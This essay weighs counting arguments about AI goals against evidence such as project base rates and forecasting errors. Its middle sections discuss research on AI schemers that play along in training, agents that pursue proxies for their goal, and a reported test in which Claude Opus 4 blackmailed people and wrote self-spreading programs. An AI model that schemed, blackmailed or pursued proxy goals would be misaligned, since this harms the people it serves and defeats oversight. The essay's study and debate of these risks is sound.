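The same question affects what it means to call a target narrow. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* discusses a definition of an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small target set from a much larger set of starting points. It also gives a reason to doubt that the target has to be small. The most natural way to measure the target's size is by its probability, but a target that the system reliably reaches is probable and therefore large.

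Suppose a room should stay between 20 and 21 degrees, and is in this range 1/16 of the time without a thermostat and 98% of the time with one. The target takes 4 bits under the first distribution and 0.03 bits under the second. If an observer thinks the thermostat is equally likely to be on or off, the target's probability is 52%, or 0.94 bits. The target range is one degree wide in all three cases.

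A reader suggested measuring the target by its probability when no agent is present. *Optimisation Measures*, the post that lists the six requirements, uses the same baseline. The researchers replied that the no-agent probability can be hard to specify. They thought it was easier when the observer is unsure whether the agent is present, as with the thermostat, because the observer already has a distribution for the case without the agent.

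Another reader proposed using entropy instead, but the researchers answered that the entropy of a continuous quantity also depends on how we describe it. If a car is equally likely to be anywhere along a kilometre of road, the entropy of its position is 0 bits when we measure in kilometres and about 10 bits when we measure in metres. Relative entropy avoids this problem, but it requires choosing a second distribution to compare the first with.

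Many people in a civilisation try to bring about good outcomes. A probability measure that leaves them out may be the right one for asking how much selection a good future requires, and good futures could be extremely improbable under it. A forecast has to include these people and whatever influence they have, and good futures may not be improbable under that measure. The two measures are the same only if nobody's efforts make good outcomes more or less likely.

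## Does an unaimed process behave like a random draw?

When salt water dries in a dish, it leaves small cubes in which sodium and chloride ions alternate in every direction. A block of 64 ions, four along each edge, with 32 of each kind, can be arranged in about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways. Only two of these alternate perfectly, so the improbability of getting one at random is 59.7 bits. Yet the cubes form, with a few flaws, whenever the water dries slowly enough, because opposite charges attract and an ion that settles next to one of the same kind soon comes loose again.

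Premise 3 is that a process with no aim reaches good outcomes about as often as the baseline implies. This is plainly false for somebody who wants regular crystals, because crystallisation favours regular arrangements with low energy. Water also forms a regular, low-energy lattice when it freezes, but the lattice is open and takes up about 9% more room than the liquid did, which can burst pipes. Whether such an arrangement is good depends on what people want from it.

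Prices are a less tidy case. After a frost destroys part of the orange crop, oranges become more expensive, so some shoppers buy apples instead and growers elsewhere ship more oranges. The shortage shrinks, although nobody is trying to match total supply to total demand. Each shopper and grower is selecting for their own financial gain, which in this case happens to help. It stops helping when the people who need something can't pay for it. Hungry people with no money don't raise the price of grain, so traders may ship it past them.

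### Where a tilt comes from

An unaimed process can favour good outcomes because it shares a cause with the standard of goodness. A grandfather's old coat may fit his grandson well, even though the tailor didn't know there would be a grandson. If there are 32 equally common builds, a stranger's coat has a 1/32 chance of fitting, which is 5 bits. If one grandson in four inherits his grandfather's build, the chance that the grandfather's coat fits is 1/4, which is only 2 bits.

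The other source of tilt is selection for something that correlates with good outcomes, as with the orange growers, and how much it helps depends on the correlation. Suppose a buyer picks the heaviest of 1,024 random cars, and weight and safety both follow a bell curve. On average, the heaviest car is 3.25 standard deviations above the mean weight. Its expected safety, in standard deviations above the mean, is 3.25 times the correlation between weight and safety.

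| Correlation | Rank of a car with the expected safety | Bits for that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 0.06% | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | top 5% | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | top 26% | 2.0 |
| 0 | top 50% | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | top 95% | 0.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the buyer therefore gets well under half of the bits, and with a negative correlation, the buyer does worse than by picking at random. The table also assumes that the correlation holds for the most extreme cars, and the theorems on proxies are a reason to doubt that.

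### The argument from the space of goals

The best documented dispute over premise 3 is about the goals that AI systems acquire in training. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that any claim about every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified". In 2013 he wrote that a superintelligence with a utility function determined by chance would do nothing that "we see as worthwhile with the galaxy". The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". SE Gyges, a critic, brings these passages together in *Counting Arguments and AI* and reads them all as one argument.

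These are three different claims. The first is only that strange minds are possible. The second is a conditional claim about a random draw, and it is hard to dispute if the draw is even roughly uniform. Only the third is a forecast about systems that people actually train, and we need premise 3 to derive it from the second.

A random draw can be non-uniform. The Alignment Forum's page *random utility function* suggests drawing a computer program from a prior that favours short programs, and using the program to score outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses random goals to represent a forecaster's ignorance. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability, and that no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance. Under these assumptions, if only one of n outcomes is good, it ranks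 highest with probability 1/n, ignoring ties. This is the same partial defence of premise 3 as in the sticky lock example, where not knowing the tilt was a reason to keep the baseline. The defence no longer applies once the forecaster knows something that distinguishes the outcomes, such as that people chose the training data.

A process that nobody controls need not have a random result. Nobody controls where the ions settle as a salt solution dries, yet they form regular crystals. Some writers nonetheless infer randomness directly from a lack of control. The post *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, for example, stresses that developers have no control over which algorithms a network ends up implementing.

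Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument that doesn't involve drawing from all possible minds. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page of online material for If Anyone Builds It, they explain why an AI might pursue something its developers didn't train it to pursue: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI that learned to paint a barn red might like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely has a mixture of such drives. All of them produce a red barn in training, but they would lead to different things if the AI became much more intelligent. The relevant space is now the set of drives that fit the training, which is far smaller than the space of all goals. The argument still requires that most of these drives turn out badly and that training doesn't favour the exceptions.

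### Carlsmith on scheming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examined a related argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A *schemer* behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Carlsmith's counting argument runs as follows:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because it plays along.
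3. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith describes this version but doesn't base his own view on it. He points out that training may favour one kind of model over the other, regardless of how many there are of each. He gives more weight to the "hazy" counting argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". Both versions assume that the model understands its situation and is pursuing some goal, and they concern only which goal it is likely to have.

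### The overfitting parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024). It uses the same reasoning to predict that trained networks will *overfit*, meaning that they will give the right answers on their training examples and fail on new ones. In the parody, networks that do well on new examples must implement fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit can give almost any answers on those examples. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one. Before deep learning, many researchers did expect models with more adjustable numbers than data points to overfit.

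Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network was trained on 992 solved problems. Suppose we draw a function at random from all those that fit the 992 answers. Belrose and Pope report that the chance that it gets more than half of the other problems right was too small for their software to compute. We can estimate it with Cramér's formula for the bits per component. With a baseline probability of 1/19,999 per problem and a required share of one half, each problem contributes 6.14 bits, for a total of about 614 million bits.

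Networks generalise on this task, so training does not resemble that draw. Wider networks generalise at least as well as narrower ones, even though they can represent more bad functions.

Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53% right on new data, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5%. It didn't end up at the poisoned networks, even though they often lay close to the good ones in the space of possible settings.

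I think this defeats the strict counting argument as an inference. A network isn't likely to learn a function of type X just because there are more functions of that type, since gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors, determines which function it learns.

Belrose and Pope argue for a stronger conclusion, that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less", which is odds of about −10 bits. Refuting an argument for scheming removes the bits it seemed to add, but it doesn't add 10 bits against scheming. Those would have to come from the low starting probability of such a specific hypothesis, or from evidence that training makes schemers less likely. Belrose and Pope briefly list some evidence about training. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes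 a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

### Are goals the right thing to count?

Someone might accept the parody as an objection to counting behaviours but still count goals. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" and a general engine that pursued whatever the slot contained, goals would explain behaviour, and Huemer's rule would permit applying the principle of indifference to goals alone. Belrose and Pope deny that training produces such a design, because an engine that can serve any goal must store a lot of information that is useless for its current one. They regard goals as descriptions people give to patterns of behaviour.

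Belrose and Pope illustrate this with an imaginary hospital system. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The plans come from a model of what hospitals do, so for a modest N the result is an ordinary, cautious operation, even though the classifier's score looks like the system's goal. For an enormous N, Belrose and Pope expect plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. They don't expect blackmail, because nothing in the past records used to train the classifier would lead it to give blackmail such a low estimate.

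This example illustrates a tilted process well. Picking the best of N plans adds roughly log₂ N bits of optimisation, measured by the classifier's ranking, to a baseline that already contains most of what people know about surgery. The example is weaker as reassurance, because a hospital that never operates also fails its patients. It is evidence against scheming, but not against harm from a badly chosen goal.

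Carlsmith agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in this thin sense. But he thinks explicit goals explain some human actions. People buy flights to New York because they want to go there and can represent how a ticket would help. If future systems plan that way, he sees no reason to call their goals mere descriptions.

### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

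Carlsmith's main answer to the parody is that expecting overfitting was reasonable before seeing the evidence. He imagines a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know about Bob is that he ate at one of them, most people would bet on Chinese. Then we learn that the week before, Bob could choose from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant much.

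Learning that Bob chose golf should somewhat change the probability that he next chooses a Chinese meal. Suppose there is an even chance that Bob picks a venue at random or that he first picks a *kind* of venue, with each kind equally likely. The probability of a Chinese meal is then 62%. Golf has a probability of 9% if he picks venues and 33% if he picks kinds, so his choice of golf lowers the chance that he picks venues from 50% to 21%, and the probability of a Chinese meal from 62% to 46%. When counting outcomes predicts a choice badly, that is evidence against using it to predict the same chooser again. For neural networks, the prediction from counting was off by hundreds of millions of bits.

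Carlsmith's more important point is that the success of deep learning shows that training strongly favours some models over others, but not whether it favours schemers. If it favours models that behave similarly on old and new data, those may include schemers, because a schemer pursues the same hidden goal on both. A schemer would do well on new examples where an overfitting network would do badly, so good test scores are weak evidence against scheming.

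After this exchange, counting possible outcomes is, on its own, weak evidence either way. Carlsmith himself says that direct evidence about what training favours would matter far more than the merits of counting, and that he would happily give counting less attention if such evidence existed.

### Counting settings instead of functions

Several people answered the parody by counting a network's settings instead of its functions. Training adjusts the settings, and many combinations of them can produce the same function. If the first three of a machine's 20 binary settings are enough to make it always answer "no", the other 17 have no effect, so 131,072 combinations give that function. Only one combination gives a function that needs all 20. A random draw of settings is therefore 131,072 times more likely to produce the simple function than the complicated one, although a random draw of functions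 would be equally likely to produce either.

A rule for addition is much shorter than a table of 100 million unrelated answers. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks should generalise, and the parody no longer applies. Commenters under Belrose and Pope's essay argued that this makes counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", and that schemers are still the more likely result. In their view, a specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that fills in "helpfulness", and a schemer can have whatever goal ends up in the blank.

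In the 20-setting machine, the result depends on how many settings the machinery for scheming fixes. Suppose a helpful model fixes 15 settings, so 32 combinations produce one. If the machinery for scheming fixes 8 settings and the other 12 can encode any goal, 4,096 combinations produce a schemer, and schemers outnumber helpful models by 128 to 1. If the machinery fixes 18 settings, only 4 combinations produce a schemer, and helpful models outnumber schemers by 8 to 1. One commenter replied that a powerful AI must be able to plan and deceive anyway, so both kinds of model need most of this machinery. Carlsmith suspects that the extra thinking a schemer has to do matters more than the simplicity of its goal.

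Another commenter asked what the counting still adds once simplicity supplies the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess near 0.6 is very likely to be close. The commenter's point seems right to me, because weighted counting is just probability, and a forecaster who uses it needs the weights.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had proved theorems about how many goals reward power-seeking, pressed this point in a 2024 memo. He thought a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of a network's possible settings leads to scheming, allowing for the many settings that are equivalent. Anybody who could do that could probably also make basic contributions to the theory of deep learning. Until somebody does, he gives the counting arguments roughly zero weight. He limited this verdict to networks that learn from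 text and then receive light training from human feedback, and explicitly excluded systems that developers train to act autonomously. Tarsney expects developers to build more and more of these agents because they could replace human labour, so the exception is a large one.

### The comparison with creationism

Gyges compares arguments about AI goals to creationist calculations that, like Hoyle's, treat a protein as a single random draw. Gyges likens this reasoning to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

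Gyges points out that these calculations leave out both selection and the similarity between things that work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could get one by slightly modifying the other. Likewise, AI developers start from existing systems, use data that people wrote, and can inspect the result before taking another step, so they don't search the whole space of minds. An untrained network is a random draw, and it produces only noise.

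The comparison exposes a real mistake, but the two cases differ in what the process selects for. Natural selection keeps proteins that work, which is the property the creationist says is improbable. Training keeps networks that score well, but the worry is about what they will do in situations the scoring didn't cover. We also know that natural selection succeeded because organisms exist, whereas nobody can yet examine a superintelligence to see whether training succeeded.

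Gyges accepts that careless developers could bring about doom, and that a system can learn a great deal about human values and still acquire ones that are bad for humans. But Gyges rejects the step from there to the claim that a good outcome is "vanishingly unlikely". That phrase does fit a comparison between the sizes of two spaces better than a judgement about whether engineers will solve a problem.

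### What trained systems get wrong

The errors of trained systems are better evidence about the tilt than any count. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews several from the last decade. One agent, rewarded when fewer unwatered tomatoes were visible, put a bucket over its head. Another had to place a red brick on top of a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end and let it fall. When keys were plentiful, an agent that had learned to open chests with them kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees quickly where they were common, then cleared the forest where they were scarce.

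None of these looks like a randomly drawn goal. A random feature of a video game would usually be something like a patch of background. The agents instead pursued things that had correlated with success in training, so selection produced the errors.

Such errors can be easy to correct when somebody spots the correlation. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent learned to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. The agent learned the intended rule, even though countless others also fitted the altered levels. But the researchers knew which correlation to break, and checking whether an agent fetches a coin is much easier than checking its motives.

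Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite case is human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who mostly don't try to maximise it. They asked more than 1,500 people online whether they would pay $1 to have a million children around the world born with one of their chromosomes. A child normally gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 43,000 children. (The If Anyone Builds It page divides by all 46 and gets 21,739.) Only 51% said yes, and the share fell to 30% at a price of $10,000. They say the poll was partly a joke, and some people may simply have distrusted the "shady superbeing" who made the offer, but it is still a fair illustration of how human drives differ from what evolution selected for. Those drives also fit a tilt better than a random draw, since people do love their children and enjoy sex, and a random set of drives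 would have included neither.

Thorstad concludes that no known example comes close to the misalignment that a catastrophe would require, and that errors should become rarer as systems see more varied situations. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own. A model hiding its real goals would also have given the same answer.

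An AI's actions are better evidence of its drives than its answers are. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that current systems are helpful to most users most of the time, but point to their behaviour in edge cases. Their first example is Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs in tests. They think such cases reveal strange drives that coincide with helpfulness only in ordinary conditions.

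These findings show that the process does not reliably hit its target. They don't fit a random draw of behaviour either, because a randomly chosen program would not produce fluent help in ordinary cases and blackmail in rare ones. Blackmail is a very human kind of wrongdoing and is common in human writing. I think the most likely explanation is that the help and the blackmail share a cause, which biases the system towards what people do and write about, both good and bad.

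A shared cause would also tend to make traits occur together. Somebody who lies in one paragraph is more likely to lie in the next, so a network that predicts text does better if it models dishonesty as a lasting trait of the writer. If this carries over to the network's own conduct, training one trait, good or bad, could bring similar ones with it. As with the well-run and badly run worlds, complete success and complete failure would then both be more likely than if the traits were independent.

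### How strong is the tilt from human data?

In the *If Anyone Builds It* piece *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, Yudkowsky and Soares are asked whether such training makes an AI more inclined to care about human concepts. They answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." A million monkeys at typewriters won't produce the works of Shakespeare. If we ask only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correct the spelling, they become astronomically more likely to succeed, but they will still fail.

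The analogy has the right form, since a tilt of t bits reduces a k-bit task to k − t bits, which may still be large. But the analogy relaxes the target instead of improving the typist. Dawkins's 28-character line about the weasel takes 133 bits for a monkey typing at random. If a typist who knows English well gave each correct next character a probability of one half, the line would take 28 bits. Knowing English would save 105 bits, but the typist's chance of producing the line would still be only about 1 in 270 million.

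If any sensible English sentence will do, however, the same typist succeeds nearly every time and the monkey still almost never does. So a forecast depends both on how far human data tilts the process and on whether a good future needs one exact set of drives, like the line from *Hamlet*, or would be safe with any of a wide range of humane ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "Caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target", which restates the fragility thesis.

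They also expect the tilt to fail because it may not last. On their account, an AI's friendly behaviour is a balance between many internal forces, and that balance depends on how intelligent the AI is and what it encounters. People's tastes in food evolved where sugar was scarce, and they lead to quite different diets where it is cheap. A system that gains the power to change its own surroundings could likewise settle into behaviour that nobody saw in training. This happens on a small scale in the examples of the keys and the trees, though the new behaviour remains closely related to the old. Neither side has evidence about how closely the two would stay related in a system much more capable than people.

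## What the argument can and cannot say about real events

Most events that people forecast already have somebody steering them, so premise 2 is false for those events. Very few arrangements of steel and concrete are bridges, but engineers regularly build bridges. A forecaster needs to know how improbable success remains after the people in charge have done their work. Large projects are useful for studying this because their managers promise a cost, a completion date and benefits in advance, and researchers can check all three.

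### How often large projects keep their promises

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management, has assembled a database of more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. The projects date back to 1910 and range from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants. He and Dan Gardner give the main results in a Next Big Idea Club summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*.

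| Standard | Share of projects | Total bits | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| On budget | about 48% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% | 7.6 | 4.1 |

About 18% of the projects that stay on budget also finish on time, and about 6% of those also deliver the promised benefits. Alexander Budzier of Oxford University gives almost the same shares for more than 22,000 projects (50% on budget, 8% on budget and on time, and 0.5% that also deliver the benefits) in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). He has written with Flyvbjerg and the two datasets may well overlap, so this is not an independent check.

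The published shares don't let us compare the 7.6 bits with the figure we would expect if the targets were independent, because they leave out how many projects finish on time, whether or not they stay on budget. If cost and time were independent, that share would have to be 18%. Suppose instead that only 10% of the over-budget projects finish on time. Then about 14% of all projects do, and under independence we would expect 6.6% to meet both targets, compared with the actual 8.5%.

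Some dependence of this kind is likely, because delays cost money. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that a one-year delay goes with about 4.6 percentage points of extra cost overrun on average. For a project the size of London's $26 billion Crossrail, that is about $1.2 billion.

In the same paper he estimates that one megaproject in ten is on budget, one in ten is on time and one in ten delivers its benefits, and multiplies these to get one success in a thousand, or 10 bits. The multiplication assumes that the three outcomes are independent. If they aren't, the true figure could be anything from zero to one in ten. The gap between 10 bits and 7.6 doesn't measure the dependence, because the database includes many projects smaller than megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more.

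### Missing a target and being useless

The targets in these figures are forecasts made before work began. If a bridge's promoter halves the cost forecast to win approval, the project will almost certainly go over it, but the finished bridge will be no worse.

The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more than planned, opened very late and ended its architect's career, but few people in Sydney would now want to be without it. Budzier also describes the opposite case, an accounting system that cost a German supermarket company half a billion euros. It started running on schedule and received awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't suit the business.

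The Channel Tunnel is harder to classify. Construction cost 80% more than forecast, and revenues were half of what its promoters expected. Flyvbjerg cites an evaluation that concluded the British economy would have been better off without it. But passengers get a fast, convenient service that private investors have in effect subsidised, so passengers and shareholders would disagree about whether the tunnel belongs in the target set.

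Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, shows how much the success rate can depend on the standard used. He examined all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016. Only 42% were on or under budget, which is 1.25 bits. But of the 131 schemes with data on benefits, 93% had benefits at least equal to their costs (0.1 bits), and 69% had benefits at least twice their costs (0.5 bits).

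These results cover only roads in one country, so they don't contradict Flyvbjerg's figures for all kinds of project. The benefits are also partly forecasts, because the agency evaluates them one or five years after a road opens and then estimates them for the rest of its useful life. Still, Chapman's list of schemes is public and complete, and he complains that outsiders can't check the databases behind the more pessimistic claims.

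### When the calculation may be wrong

The project data come from thousands of cases. Where there are none, a forecaster might calculate k from a model and conclude that a good outcome has a chance of 2^−k. This number is the probability of a good outcome *if the model is right*. Let A mean that the argument is sound and G that the outcome is good. Then

P(G) = P(G | A) P(A) + P(G | not A) P(not A).

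Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 40% chance of a good outcome if it is. The overall chance of a good outcome is then at least 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

| k in the argument | Chance if the argument is sound | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | 2.0% |

The overall improbability therefore can't exceed 5.6 bits, the sum of 4.3 bits for the argument being wrong and 1.3 bits for a good outcome if it is wrong. Once k exceeds about 10 bits, further work on it is wasted effort, and the forecaster would do better to look for mistakes in the argument.

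Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) start from the formula in *Probing the Improbable* and apply it to reassuring reports about catastrophes. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed report leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They point out that the same correction lowers extremely high estimates. It therefore also applies to a forecaster who is 99.9999% sure of a bad future.

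Error rates elsewhere can help us judge whether a 5% chance of error is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in 88% of them.

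They also separate three things that can fail: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. In the argument from bits, the theory is ordinary probability and the calculation is often a single multiplication, so both are fairly unlikely to be wrong. The model, which includes the baseline and the assumptions about dependence, is much more likely to be wrong. Hoyle multiplied correctly, but his model included only a single random trial.

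A second argument helps if it could not be wrong for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. With the same 40% as before, the minimum falls from 2% to 0.1%, or 10 bits. It falls much less if both arguments use the same doubtful baseline.

The minimum also depends on the 40%, which needs its own justification. For a lottery ticket, it would be far too high. As with the sticky lock, somebody who suspects that the drawing machine is biased but doesn't know which balls it favours should keep the original forecast of 27 bits. Uncertainty about the model raises the probability of a good outcome only if the ways in which the model might fail make good outcomes more likely. Such ways are fairly easy to think of for a civilisation full of people who want things to go well, though some of those people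 might also make things worse.

### Records instead of counts

Almost no arrangement of a Boeing 747's parts can fly, which is why Hoyle chose it as his example. But passengers can estimate their risk of a crash from past flights, without knowing how many arrangements are possible or how few of them can fly. If a type of airliner has made 10 million flights and crashed on two of them, a sensible estimate for tonight's flight is a 1 in 5 million chance of a crash.

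Bayes' rule explains why a record of successful flights so quickly outweighs a prior belief that success is unlikely. Suppose someone gives odds of a billion to one, or 30 bits, that each flight is a random draw with a 1 in 2^100 chance of success, rather than that the aircraft nearly always works. One successful flight gives 100 bits of evidence that the aircraft is reliable, so the odds now favour reliability by 70 bits.

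A track record is useful because it includes the effects of engineers, inspectors and pilots, and of any dependence between parts, without anybody having to list them. But it describes the process that produced it, and that process can change. The Boeing 737 had flown for half a century when airlines introduced the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the new aircraft crashed within two years because of a system that earlier versions didn't have.

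The record also has to show the relevant ability. A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an imaginary dialogue about AI risk, considers a development team that notices and fixes three problems, one after another. The team repaired each problem only after it occurred and prevented none of them, so its record should make us expect a fourth. If the fourth would be fatal, a record of preventing problems would be much more reassuring.

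Forecasters can be too quick to decide that no record applies, a mistake Budzier calls the "uniqueness trap". In his research, the strongest warning sign of a cost blowout was that people on a project had started to call it unique, after which they stopped learning from earlier projects. Some things really are new, but someone who ignores other tunnels when forecasting the first tunnel under a particular river should be able to name the difference that matters.

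### Multiplying too little

People who estimate without a record tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most participants preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing it each time, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The probability of drawing seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the single draw was the better bet.

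Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained this by *anchoring*, in which people start from the 90% and don't reduce it enough. They suggested that planners make the same mistake when a project needs many steps to succeed. Conversely, people underestimate the chance that at least one part of a complex system will fail when each part is unlikely to.

van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, wonders whether ordinary experience with dependent stages has something to do with this failure to multiply. A student who has passed the first five exams of a course will probably pass the sixth, so somebody used to such cases may be too generous when the stages really are independent, like separate locks.

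A vivid story can even make two events together seem more likely than one of them alone, although they never can be. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described asking professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, and they gave higher estimates than those asked about a break alone. The probability of a break alone includes breaks for any reason, but the invasion supplied a reason that was easy to imagine.

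### Splitting an event into cases

The way a question lists the possibilities can also change the answer. According to *support theory*, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events, and a description that names more cases brings more evidence to mind. Splitting the same event into more cases therefore tends to raise the total probability people give it.

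The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, describes somebody who puts the chance of war at 50%, then gives 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the chance of war must be higher than 50%. He had made a similar mistake when estimating the chance that *cryonics*, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He listed so many categories of failure, each with its own "other", that the "other reasons" alone added up to 75%. He corrected this in a later version.

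*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how such a list can make almost anything look likely. Suppose an event could happen in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.5%, for a total of 10%. Someone who guesses 3% for each way, which sounds cautious, gets 60%. The post adds that people rarely write out the sum, and instead call the case "disjunctive" and leave the listener to overestimate the total.

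### Multiplying too much

Yudkowsky's *multiple-stage fallacy* is the mistake of splitting an event into many required stages, giving each a cautious probability, and multiplying them into a very small number. His main example, as *multiple stage fallacy* recounts it, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four, and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, whereas two more stages at 50% would have given 25%.

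Passing a stage should have raised the estimate for the next one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise he is weak and passes each with a probability of 0.4. His chance of passing the first stage is 50%, as Silver thought. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, not 1.6%, because a strong candidate passes them all about half the time. After four successes he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets gave. An estimate of 11% in August would still have been low, and *multiple stage fallacy* allows that Silver may have been right to give a low figure.

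Yudkowsky identifies two other errors. A forecaster may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. Forecasters are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. In an example from the dialogue about AI risk, something with a true probability of 90% is split into 24 required steps, so each step needs an average probability of 99.6%. Someone who hesitates to go that high and gives each step 95% gets 29% overall.

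This affects the argument from bits because each value component on a long list is a required stage. A forecaster who gives each of 24 components a 95% chance adds 1.8 bits in total, and much of that could come from reluctance to give a probability as high as 99.6%.

Yudkowsky went too far when he called the method "a doomed methodology" and concluded that people should avoid it altogether. The chain rule is true, and the commenter who described the development team joked that rejecting it is the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". jefftk, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier stages. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and that this works much better than guessing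 the total. Those businesses have records for every step, though, which neither jefftk nor Silver had.

### Is catastrophe the conjunction, or is success?

The choice of what to split can decide a forecast before anybody estimates a probability. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided AI catastrophe into five stages in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the estimates in a long reply:

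| What has to happen, given the earlier stages | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build AI that could seize power | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to make it safe | 30% |
| Better methods fail as well | 30% |
| People don't notice the danger and shut it down | 40% |
| The AI is able to defeat humanity | 80% |
| **All five** | **2.6%** |

Here catastrophe requires every step to happen, which takes 5.3 bits, whereas in the argument from bits it is success that requires every step. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each step an 80% chance. If catastrophe requires five steps, its chance is 33%. If success requires five steps, success has a 33% chance, which leaves 67% for catastrophe. A consistent forecaster would get the same answer from both lists, since the two outcomes have to add up to 100%, but few people's guesses are that consistent.

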